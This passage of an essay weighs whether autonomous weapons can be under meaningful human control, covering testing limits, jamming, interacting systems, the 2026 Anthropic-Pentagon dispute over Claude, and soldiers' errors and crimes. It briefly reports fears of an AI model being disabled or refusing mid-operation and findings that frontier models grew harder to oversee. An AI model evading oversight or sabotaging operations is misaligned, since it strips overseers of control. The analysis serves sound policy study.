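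A weapon that misses people in this way is more useless than dangerous, and most soldiers who try to fool a weapon will only want it to miss them. It is more worrying if a trick makes the weapon attack something else, as when a decoy transmitter on the roof of a clinic draws an attack there.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that commanders should follow the limits Wood recommends and use the weapon only in places and at times that resemble its tests. This works well over open sea, where little can confuse the weapon. It works less well in a long land war where the enemy has captured a few of the weapons and had months to experiment on them. The commander can choose the area and hour of the attack but not how the enemy behaves. Engineers can retrain the network on the enemy's new tricks, but then they have to test it again.

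### Lost links and short warnings

To stop a weapon, a person has to receive information, understand it, decide, and get the order to the weapon before it strikes. Jamming can block messages in both directions, and speed can leave no time to decide. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 1,500 metres, roughly the effective range of the Phalanx gun, in five seconds. A sailor who needs ten seconds to check a target cannot supervise the gun at that range, however good the connection is.

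Armies most want autonomy where communication links fail. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, largely because the drones no longer depended on a constant radio link. These figures are some of the best public evidence on how reliable such systems are in the field, but they mostly measure whether a drone reaches a target that a person has chosen. There seem to be no comparable public figures on how often weapons that choose their own targets choose the wrong ones.

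Speed is a problem even when a person formally approves each strike. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough. They said software that identifies and recommends targets leaves people less time to step in.

Designers can make a weapon fly home or destroy itself when it loses its link, but a crew that chose the weapon because of jamming has little use for one that aborts its mission whenever the enemy jams it. The crew will usually want the weapon to continue, and must then rely only on what they anticipated beforehand.

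Sailors may have enough control over a Phalanx gun because they decide when to put it into automatic mode, and few harmless things fly at a warship at 300 metres per second. A lost communications link or high speed therefore makes a weapon uncontrollable only if its crew also cannot predict what it will do.

### What tests can establish

Suppose a weapon's software has a rule to attack any radar that transmits in a certain frequency band with a certain pulse pattern. An engineer can read that rule and work out how the weapon will respond to any signal, even one that nobody has ever transmitted. Engineers cannot do this with a neural network, because its behaviour depends on all its numerical parameters together, and usually no single parameter represents "tank". Researchers can partly explain how some networks work, but not well enough to predict every output.

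They therefore have to test the network, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 different forms. Testers instead take a sample and draw statistical conclusions. As a rule of thumb, if a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need 300 perfect trials to be that confident of a rate below 1 per cent, and about 300,000 for a rate below one in 100,000, all in conditions that represent the battlefield. No number of trials brings this upper limit to zero. Armies can't afford 300,000 live trials, so they do much of the testing in simulation and then have to worry about whether the simulation is realistic.

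People often rely on things they don't understand, though. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence of what it did. Engineers can also surround a network with simple code they can read. A rule that blocks any attack outside certain coordinates will hold whatever the network's output is, provided the weapon's position data is accurate. This limits where mistakes can happen, but it doesn't help the weapon distinguish a bus from a troop carrier inside the permitted area.

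In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for CNA, Lewis (2018) argued that common fears about autonomous weapons either went beyond what the technology could do or ignored that armies use weapons as one part of a larger process. He judged the real risk from these weapons to be low, but warned that AI could make targeting decisions harder to understand, much as in "signature strikes", where forces attack people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are. His low estimate of the risk predates the current wars. His point about process still holds, but it helps only if someone else in the process can catch the network's mistakes.

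### Systems that react to each other

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used software to price a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 every round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds, and the actual price rose above $23 million before anyone corrected it.

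Opposing weapons could get into a similar loop. Suppose one side's drones move towards any enemy radar that switches on, and the other side's radars switch on when drones come closer. Each approach then activates more radars, which attract more drones, until a weapon comes within range and fires. Both armies may have tested their own systems thoroughly, but neither could have tested how the two interact, because the enemy keeps its software secret and changes it during the war.

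The premise that autonomous weapons could start a battle by accident rests mostly on analogy, since there is no well-documented case of it. Limits on the number of weapons and their ammunition would also contain the damage. Stock markets have had a similar problem with trading software, and exchanges deal with it by suspending trading for everyone when prices move too fast. Nobody has the authority to suspend a battle for both sides, but two governments could agree on a similar measure in advance.

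Unlike opacity, this is just as much a problem for simple weapons. Anyone could read both booksellers' rules in a minute.

### Software as a form of human control

Tim McFarland, who studies the law of new weapons, thinks much of this argument misunderstands autonomous weapons. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, he argued that people keep control of such a weapon because they wrote the software that determines, "barring malfunctions", whether and when it attacks and how it responds to changes. In his view, people either make a decision live or specify the decision process earlier, so autonomous control is human control whether or not anyone can intervene.

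McFarland says that meaningful control requires whatever human or technical measures will keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law. Those measures may or may not include a person in or on the loop.

For weapons that follow written rules, he is largely right. A Harpy attacks a radar because engineers described that kind of radar and a crew sent it to look for one, so it would be strange to say that the Harpy had taken the decision away from them. But people can write instructions without controlling what the instructions do. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. Administrators could have blocked it by making a machine falsely report that it was already infected, so he had the program install another copy one time in seven regardless. That was so often that the copies overwhelmed thousands of machines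 within hours, and Morris could not stop the program even though he had written all its instructions.

The person who writes a weapon's instructions is also rarely the person who uses it. A programmer may have known exactly what a rule would do, but this gives the commander control only if the commander knows it too. McFarland shows that the behaviour of a rule-based weapon comes from people. Whether the people who use the weapon can foresee that behaviour depends on the quality of the software, manuals and training.

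McFarland's argument is harder to defend for learned systems. People still choose the network's design, the training images and the measure of success, but nobody writes the numbers that determine whether a given shape counts as a tank. McFarland includes software that learns because people wrote the learning process, but by that reasoning Simpson's engineers controlled their program even when it was wrong three times out of four.

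A reader asked in the comments below the post how programmers could control a weapon that had since learned something new. The reply was that developers would have to restrict what the weapon could learn, and verify its software like any other program, to guarantee lawful behaviour. It did not specify whether they must anticipate every change or only keep the weapon within acceptable limits. The statistics of testing rule out certainty for a network that has to recognise targets, but developers may be able to guarantee a low enough error rate within narrow limits.

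Much of the worry about learning goes away if the network stops learning before it is deployed. The weapon's behavior then can't change through learning in the field, and every copy behaves like the one the engineers tested. But a frozen network can still produce a wrong output for an image it hasn't processed before.

McFarland's exception for malfunctions covers some serious accidents. In October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of control during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha and fired on nearby soldiers, killing nine and injuring fourteen. A computer could aim the gun automatically, and early press reports suggested a software fault. But a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small broken pin in the gear that switched the gun between manual and motorized movement.

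If the inquiry was right, Lohatlha is weak evidence that killer robots are dangerous, because a crane could fail in the same way. Writers still cite it as a warning about them. The accident does show that the phrase "barring malfunctions" excludes some of the cases in which people most need control. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 are more relevant to AI, because part of the problem was how the system classified what it detected.

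### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an argument about the reliability of AI in weapons reached the American courts. Anthropic, an AI company, makes Claude, a large language model that US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

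Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement that professional troops show every day. But he did not object to them in principle. He thought they might become critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability. He wrote this in February 2026, and the models have improved a good deal since.

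According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The department did not really argue that Claude was reliable enough. When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

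The government's case concerned the supplier's reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that government lawyers told the court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware.

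This is very close to the critics' premise about opacity, though it came from the side that wanted fewer restrictions. If the department cannot examine a model well enough to rule out sabotage, it will also struggle to examine one well enough to let it choose targets. The tasks differ because a saboteur hides faults on purpose, while ordinary errors are easier to find by testing. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the difficulty also applies to models from whichever company replaces Anthropic.

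Anthropic replied that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The U.S. District Court found that the government had offered no evidence to the contrary. Deployed models don't change by themselves, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The ban on autonomous warfare was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

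The two sides also disagreed about who should decide. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but claimed the right to withhold a product from uses it could not safely perform. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The department has also wanted the models themselves to comply. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely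 Say No*, found that it had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

The government has a good point about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But giving the decision to elected officials doesn't make the weapon work better. Allowing "all lawful uses" doesn't settle the matter either, because an attack with a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians in the setting where it is used would be unlawful whoever approved it.

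The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that, although Anthropic has no kill switch, it still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department cannot use the same old version for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deliberate subversion and did not cover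 a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Neither ruling decided whether anyone can control an autonomous weapon that runs on a frontier model.

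The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model within autonomous weapons. The Pentagon uses such models for intelligence analysis and planning, and reportedly used Claude in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict but said that humans make the final decisions.

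Researchers found in 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee in several respects. That would be a strong reason not to let them select targets. The finding applies much less to the small image-recognition networks that can run on a drone, which have a narrower task and fewer ways to go wrong.

### How much the premises prove

The opacity of weapons that use machine learning supports the claim that they cannot be *fully* controlled in any setting. Testing can lower the likely error rate but cannot rule out an unexpected failure, even over open sea. The problem of unfamiliar conditions supports the same claim, because nobody can list in advance everything a weapon might encounter. Neither premise shows that the remaining risk is too high, because that depends on how often the weapon makes mistakes and who is nearby when it does.

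The other considerations show only that some weapons cannot be controlled in some settings. An enemy can exploit a neural network's weaknesses only with the time and opportunity to find them. Jamming and speed matter only where the crew also cannot foresee what the weapon will do. Dangerous interactions require an opposing system that reacts, though they can affect rule-based weapons as well as those that use machine learning.

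This is not enough for the strict argument, whose second premise is that autonomous weapons *cannot* be under human control. A Phalanx defending a ship far from civilian traffic is a counterexample. The critics' case is much stronger against a weapon with a learned target recogniser that spends hours under jamming, searching a populated district for an enemy who has studied the weapon. Its crew cannot predict its choices with much confidence or correct them.

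To extend that case to a ban on all autonomous weapons, critics must also argue that armies will not keep to the settings in which control is possible. The war in Ukraine gives some support to this claim about how armies behave, because jamming there pushes both sides towards weapons that nobody can call back.

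## The reply that armed people cannot be controlled either

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept much of this and still ask what the critics are comparing the weapons with. Soldiers also misread unfamiliar situations, lose radio contact and do things that nobody foresaw. But the reply usually runs together three kinds of failure:

- A soldier makes an honest error by trying to do what the commander wants but getting the facts wrong.
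- A soldier loses self-control when fear, exhaustion or anger overwhelms the judgement he or she would normally show.
- A soldier disobeys orders or commits a crime by knowing what the orders or the law require and deliberately doing something else.

A commander can control a soldier without controlling the results of the soldier's actions. In February 2010 an American sniper in Afghanistan shot a local farmer who had climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon, shortly after gunmen had attacked an Afghan army vehicle nearby. Stricter discipline would not have saved the farmer, because the sniper was doing what his superiors wanted, but better information might have. When a soldier murders a prisoner, a lack of information is usually not the cause.

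### Honest mistakes

The farmer's death is one of six cases in a 2018 study of human control that Larry Lewis wrote for CNA. Lewis reviewed American operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, building on his earlier analyses for the US military, and looked for patterns in what had gone wrong.

Lewis found that misidentification, in which troops attack civilians they mistake for the enemy, caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. People often assume instead that civilians die in attacks because they are too close to a real target.

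In May 2011, for example, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week and had used a position near that ridge before. None of the figures wore a woman's headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. Nobody panicked or disobeyed an order, and the commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

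The soldiers in Kunar may have felt they had little time, but in Uruzgan province in February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone followed a small convoy for about three and a half hours, believing it was on its way to attack an American team. Analysts watching the same video from another site reported that children were present, but they had no direct line to the team on the ground, and the drone crew did not pass the report on. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people running from the wreckage in brightly coloured clothes of a kind that Afghan women wear. People were involved at every stage, and some of them had the right information.

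Troops also mistake their own side for the enemy. Lewis reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties, or 17 per cent, in the main combat phase of the Iraq war in 2003. In the worst of his cases, a Marine company in Nasiriyah called for air support without knowing that another company had already crossed a bridge to the north. Controllers told the pilots of A-10 attack aircraft that no friendly forces were beyond the bridge. The aircraft attacked at least eight times in about 20 minutes. When the Marines under fire tried to retreat, the other company told the pilots not to let them back across. At least ten Marines died. If Lewis's total includes them, this one mistaken belief accounts for more than half of the 19 friendly-fire casualties.

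Lewis's figures show that misidentification causes a large part of the harm, but neither percentage is an error rate, so they don't show how often soldiers misidentify people. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks and ten harm civilians, five of them because of misidentification. Misidentification then accounts for half the harmful attacks but occurs in only 0.5 per cent of all attacks. If the army had carried out only 100 attacks, with the same ten harmful ones, the share would still be half but the error rate would be 5 per cent.

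Later events in Afghanistan are better evidence about control. From 2005 the international force tried new rules for approving operations and new directives from its commanders, with little effect on the worst incidents. In May 2009 an American attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by US estimates. General Stanley McChrystal then took command and made protecting civilians a priority. Planners began to position snipers beforehand so that troops would rely less on artillery or bombs. They also began to use surveillance to learn about normal daily life in an area before treating anything there as suspicious. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, without apparent harm to its missions or its own safety.

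Lewis attributes the improvement to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment, and the same reasoning underlies his doubts about focusing on the trigger pull. Other things about the war also changed in those years, so the new methods may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that a command can reduce honest error without improving individual soldiers' judgment, although this one took eight years to learn how.

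On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's recordings later showed that the airliner had been climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had misread the computer's accurate data and reported that the plane was descending towards them. The navy's investigators attributed this partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already expect.

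### The soldier critics have in mind

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that such failures are normal. He says critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Human Rights Watch, for example, imagined a frightened mother running after children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, while a robot might attack them. Heller asks the reader to suppose that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die, that there is fighting all around him, and that the children are fifteen-year-old boys. The soldier could still read the scene correctly, but Heller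 thinks he is very likely to get it wrong.

Many of the weaknesses that Heller lists are biases in fast, intuitive thinking, and they lead to honest errors more than to loss of self-control. A soldier who has survived an ambush by a man in civilian robes will overestimate the danger from the next man in robes. A soldier who has merely imagined such an ambush may do the same. A commander who learns that three wanted men are in a white Jeep with a black roof may strike one without asking how many such Jeeps are in the area. These are illustrations, and Heller takes the Jeep from a hypothetical case by the RAND Corporation. For other weaknesses he relies on experiments:

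| People tested | Setting | Result, according to Heller |
|---|---|---|
| US military cadets | Laboratory, with brief glimpses of men holding guns or tools | More tools mistaken for guns after pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress |
| Students | Laboratory, holding either a gun or a ball | Those holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands |
| Patriot missile operators | Simulated aircraft tracks | Misleading information caused more errors if it came early |
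| 2,000 US soldiers | Shooting simulation | A quarter hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets |
| Soldiers | Shooting test after 49 minutes of demanding mental work | 16% more likely to shoot in error |
| Police officers | Staged encounters with armed or surrendering suspects | Anxiety almost doubled wrong decisions, to nearly 20% |
| Army Rangers and Navy SEALs | Simulated combat with little sleep and harsh weather | Mental performance fell by more than alcohol intoxication would cause |

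None of these experiments took place in combat. Heller's evidence from real operations consists mainly of disasters such as the *Vincennes*. In 2015, US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, partly because its arches matched those of a nearby Taliban base, although such arches are common in the region. In August 2021, a drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model, and the drone's operators ignored signs that this was a different one. These cases prove that such biases can lead to deaths in war, but not how often they do, because investigators do not look for bias in the many decisions that turned out well.

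The experiments' general finding is probably right, and soldiers may well make more errors in real combat than in a simulation. But the researchers deliberately made the tasks fast and ambiguous, so the error rates do not apply to everything soldiers do. Two of the studies also support Heller's argument less well than he suggests.

Heller cites experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues, published in 2002, in which people wrongly shot unarmed black men on a screen more often than unarmed white men. He describes the participants as police officers, but they were students and other members of the public. When Correll's group tested real officers in a 2007 study, the officers were more accurate than civilians, and race affected how quickly they responded but had much less effect on whether they shot. This suggests that training can help.

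In the other study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. That is alarming, but because the cadets were willing to obey, it is a failure of their judgement and not of their commander's control over them.

Heller doubts that armies can train these weaknesses away. Teaching people about their biases does little, and telling them they will have to account for their decisions helps only somewhat. In a realistic simulation of naval air defence, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. He finds one promising remedy for the effects of emotion, which is to change the situation in which people choose, as a cafeteria does when it puts the healthy food first. He rejects it for soldiers because armies do not choose the situations their soldiers meet in combat. That claim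 is too strong, because although the planners in Afghanistan could not decide when insurgents would attack, they could spare troops some choices under fire by placing snipers in advance.

### Disobedience and crime

In the late summer and autumn of 2006, an army team asked 1,320 American soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq about their conduct towards civilians (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). The army had surveyed mental health in Iraq before, but this time the commanders there also asked for questions on ethics. These covered attitudes, such as whether troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, as well as behaviour, training, and willingness to report a comrade.

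About 10 per cent of the troops reported mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* (2007) reported that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and that fewer than half would report a fellow service member for mistreating a civilian.

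The combined figure of 10 per cent covers acts of very different seriousness. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008) gives separate estimates for these acts among junior male soldiers nine months into a tour. In 2006, 5.3 per cent reported needlessly hitting or kicking a non-combatant, 10.9 per cent needlessly damaging property, and 34.6 per cent insulting or cursing non-combatants in their presence. In addition, 5.7 per cent said members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement, and 10 per cent said members "modified" them to accomplish the mission.

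These numbers could be too low, because people tend to underreport their own misconduct even in an anonymous survey. They could also be too high for the force as a whole, since the Sun Journal reported that the team had concentrated on units that had seen the most combat. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General warned that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that attitudes predict behaviour only weakly.

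Officials took that point further than the results allowed. In *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, a military news report, Sara Wood (2007) writes that the acting surgeon general said troops with such thoughts had not acted on them or mistreated any non-combatants. That is hard to reconcile with the tenth of the troops who reported mistreating non-combatants.

Some of this misconduct looks more like loss of self-control than deliberate disobedience. In the 2007 survey, 19.1 per cent of soldiers who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress reported needlessly damaging property, compared with 9.9 per cent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for time spent outside their bases. This fits Heller's claim that angry and frightened people behave worse, though it does not prove that stress caused the damage.

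General David Petraeus, who commanded the force in Iraq, responded to the 2006 results with a letter telling troops to obey the law and to speak up when comrades broke it. By the autumn of 2007 soldiers rated their ethics training more highly, and fewer said that their units modified the rules of engagement. But reports of mistreatment had hardly changed, and soldiers were no more willing to report one another. More intensive training may have worked better. Late that year, leaders in one infantry brigade began using film clips to discuss battlefield ethics with their soldiers. Soldiers there afterwards reported less misconduct, though part of that improvement could have come from changes in the fighting.

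Surveys are a poor way to find serious crimes that soldiers conceal. In 2020, an official inquiry led by Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents in Afghanistan, and that 25 current or former members of the Australian forces had taken part, some as accessories. Some patrol commanders had new soldiers shoot a prisoner as their first kill, and soldiers put weapons or radios beside bodies to make the dead look like fighters. None of the killings was a doubtful decision made under fire. The findings were not criminal convictions, but they followed a four-year inquiry that heard more than 400 witnesses.

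This was only partly disobedience, because the new soldiers were obeying their patrol commanders, who were deceiving the officers above them. Control worked well at the bottom of the hierarchy but had broken down a few levels up, where senior officers depended on reports from the people they were supposed to control. Furner examines an American case with a similar structure in a thesis for the US Army's staff college. In 2007, near Baghdad, a first sergeant decided to kill four unarmed detainees and influenced other soldiers to join in.

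Soldiers can also disobey by not fighting. S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that, on average, no more than 15 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy during an engagement. If he was right, commanders could not rely on most of their infantrymen even to fire. He said the figure came from group interviews with about 400 infantry companies soon after they had fought.

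Historians now doubt that Marshall ever collected data on how many soldiers fired. Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notebooks showed no sign of the statistics, and that an officer who had accompanied him to many interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". The historian Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the Second World War, and found little sign of widespread refusal to fire. Some officers complained that their men fired too much. Some soldiers surely do hold their fire, but Marshall's 15 per cent figure is not reliable evidence of how many.

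### Arkin's case for better-behaved machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses much of this evidence in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) to argue that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He quotes the 2006 survey at length. He also repeats Marshall's figure as fact and mistakes the 400 companies for 400 men. These errors matter little to his argument, because men who don't shoot would be a problem for their commanders but hardly a threat to civilians.

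He gives six reasons for his view. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It can carry sensors that detect more than human eyes and ears. Designers can leave out fear and anger, as well as the human habit of forcing new facts into an expected story, which he thinks contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster. A robot can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report their crimes, which would matter in units where fewer than half would report a comrade.

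In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin predicted that machines would outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He doesn't claim that anyone has built such a robot. At the time, his laboratory had tested its own prototype only in simulation. In a later exchange, he named room clearing, countersniper operations and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone as suitable missions. He thinks that if robots did prove better than soldiers, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

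A poor human record does not show that any machine has a better one. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly open fire in 2 per cent of doubtful encounters. A machine in their place might do so in 0.2 per cent or in 20 per cent, and the only way to find out is to test it in the same conditions. Image recognition has improved greatly since Arkin first wrote, but without public error rates for weapons that choose their own targets, outsiders cannot compare them with soldiers. Even a lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. A machine that made half as many mistakes per attack, but carried out three times as many attacks, would make one and a half times as many mistakes overall.

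Arkin's argument is most convincing about loss of self-control. A machine without anger will not kill a prisoner to avenge a friend, and it will not become less careful after two nights without sleep. It would not plant a radio on a body unprompted, though it might obey a patrol commander who wanted prisoners dead. The argument is less convincing about honest mistakes. A robot at the observation post in Kunar could have watched the girls for longer, because nobody would have died if they had turned out to be a threat. But armies would often use robots to protect soldiers, and if there had been soldiers at the post too, waiting would have put them at risk. To do better than a human in that situation, the robot would have had to recognise a sickle, and Arkin listed telling combatants from non-combatants among the unsolved problems.

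Some of the advantages he describes do not require autonomy. Better sensors and faster ways of combining information could also help a human decide. A remotely operated robot does not put its operator's life at risk, so the operator can wait too. If autonomous weapons are to replace soldiers, the fair comparison is with soldiers who have the best available equipment, not with the exhausted recruit in Heller's example.

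### Imperfect control and hardly any control

The evidence easily supports the premise that no commander fully controls armed soldiers. One well-documented case, such as Kunar, would be enough to establish it, and the Australian killings show that even experienced troops in a disciplined army can escape control for years.

Some people who make this reply seem to rely on a stronger premise, that soldiers are barely under control at all, so a machine could hardly be worse. The evidence does not support this for the armies it covers. About nine in ten of the troops surveyed in 2006, a group that had seen a lot of combat, reported no physical mistreatment of civilians or needless damage to their property. Even if the true rate of misconduct was twice what they admitted, most were following the rules. In Afghanistan, casualties fell after commanders changed how their forces planned and fought,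 which would be surprising if commanders had little influence over what soldiers did. However, most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and some militias and badly led armies probably have almost no control over their fighters.

Some patrols or companies within a good army may also be "barely controlled". But when investigators find such a unit, governments treat it as a scandal and may disband it or prosecute its members. They do not excuse its conduct on the grounds that all soldiers are imperfect. An army that fielded a weapon with the same record could not defend it by pointing to that unit.

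## Whether soldiers and machines fail in comparable ways

A rule requiring perfect control over weapons would also abolish armies, because soldiers cannot be perfectly controlled. This is a sufficient answer to anyone who demands perfect control, but a defender of autonomous weapons needs further premises to conclude that lack of control is no objection to them.

One version of the objection claims that commanders control soldiers and machines about equally well. This does not follow from the fact that their control over both is imperfect. A driver with worn brakes and a driver with no brakes both lack full control of their cars, but the first may still be able to stop at a red light.

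People accept soldiers who cannot be fully controlled partly because a state without soldiers could not defend itself. That reason covers machines only if they replace soldiers or do something just as necessary, so accepting one source of uncontrolled force does not by itself commit people to accepting another. Suppose an army's soldiers carry out ten wrongful attacks a year, and machines doing the same work would carry out four. Replacing the soldiers would reduce the total to four, but using the machines alongside them would raise it to fourteen. A defender of the additional machines could still argue that they prevent worse harm elsewhere, for example by making artillery unnecessary, but that claim would need separate evidence.

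The defence depends on how soldiers and machines compare. Critics have proposed that they differ in whether their errors are independent, whether they understand what an order is for, whether punishment can deter them, how cheaply an army can copy them, and how well anyone can test and repair them.

### Many small failures or one large one

People in the same situation often reach different conclusions. When the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988, the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat. Two copies of one program would have made the same decision if given the same data.

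Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, considers the spread of a single mistake a key difference between soldiers and machines. He calls humans "idiosyncratic" and thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make precisely the same mistake, whereas a software flaw is probably present in every weapon of the same type. He therefore wants armies to consider "aggregate damage potential", meaning the harm that all the weapons of one type could do together before anyone stopped them. In one of his examples, the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. The line's location was well known, but testers had not found out what the software would do there.

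A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 units, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out a wrongful attack during the operation. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether the units are soldiers or machines and whether or not their failures are connected. What changes is the spread around that average. If *n* is the number of units, *p* is each unit's chance of failure and *r* is the correlation between any two units, the variance of the total is

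*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent units, and the part inside them accounts for pairs of units that tend to fail together. When *r* is 0, one unit's failure doesn't change the likelihood that another will fail, and when *r* is 1, either all the units fail or none does.

| Correlation | Variance | Chance of no wrongful attack | Chance of ten or more |
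|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | 37% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 0.01 | about 11 | 79% | about 3% |
| 1 | about 999 | 99.9% | 0.1%, and then all 1,000 |

The probabilities in the middle row depend on the correlation and on the choice of a common statistical model, in which the underlying error rate varies from one operation to the next. Under that model, a correlation of only 0.01 makes ten or more wrongful attacks about 300,000 times as likely, but it also makes an operation with no wrongful attacks more likely. An army whose weapons all share one flaw will usually see nothing wrong and may conclude that the weapons are safe.

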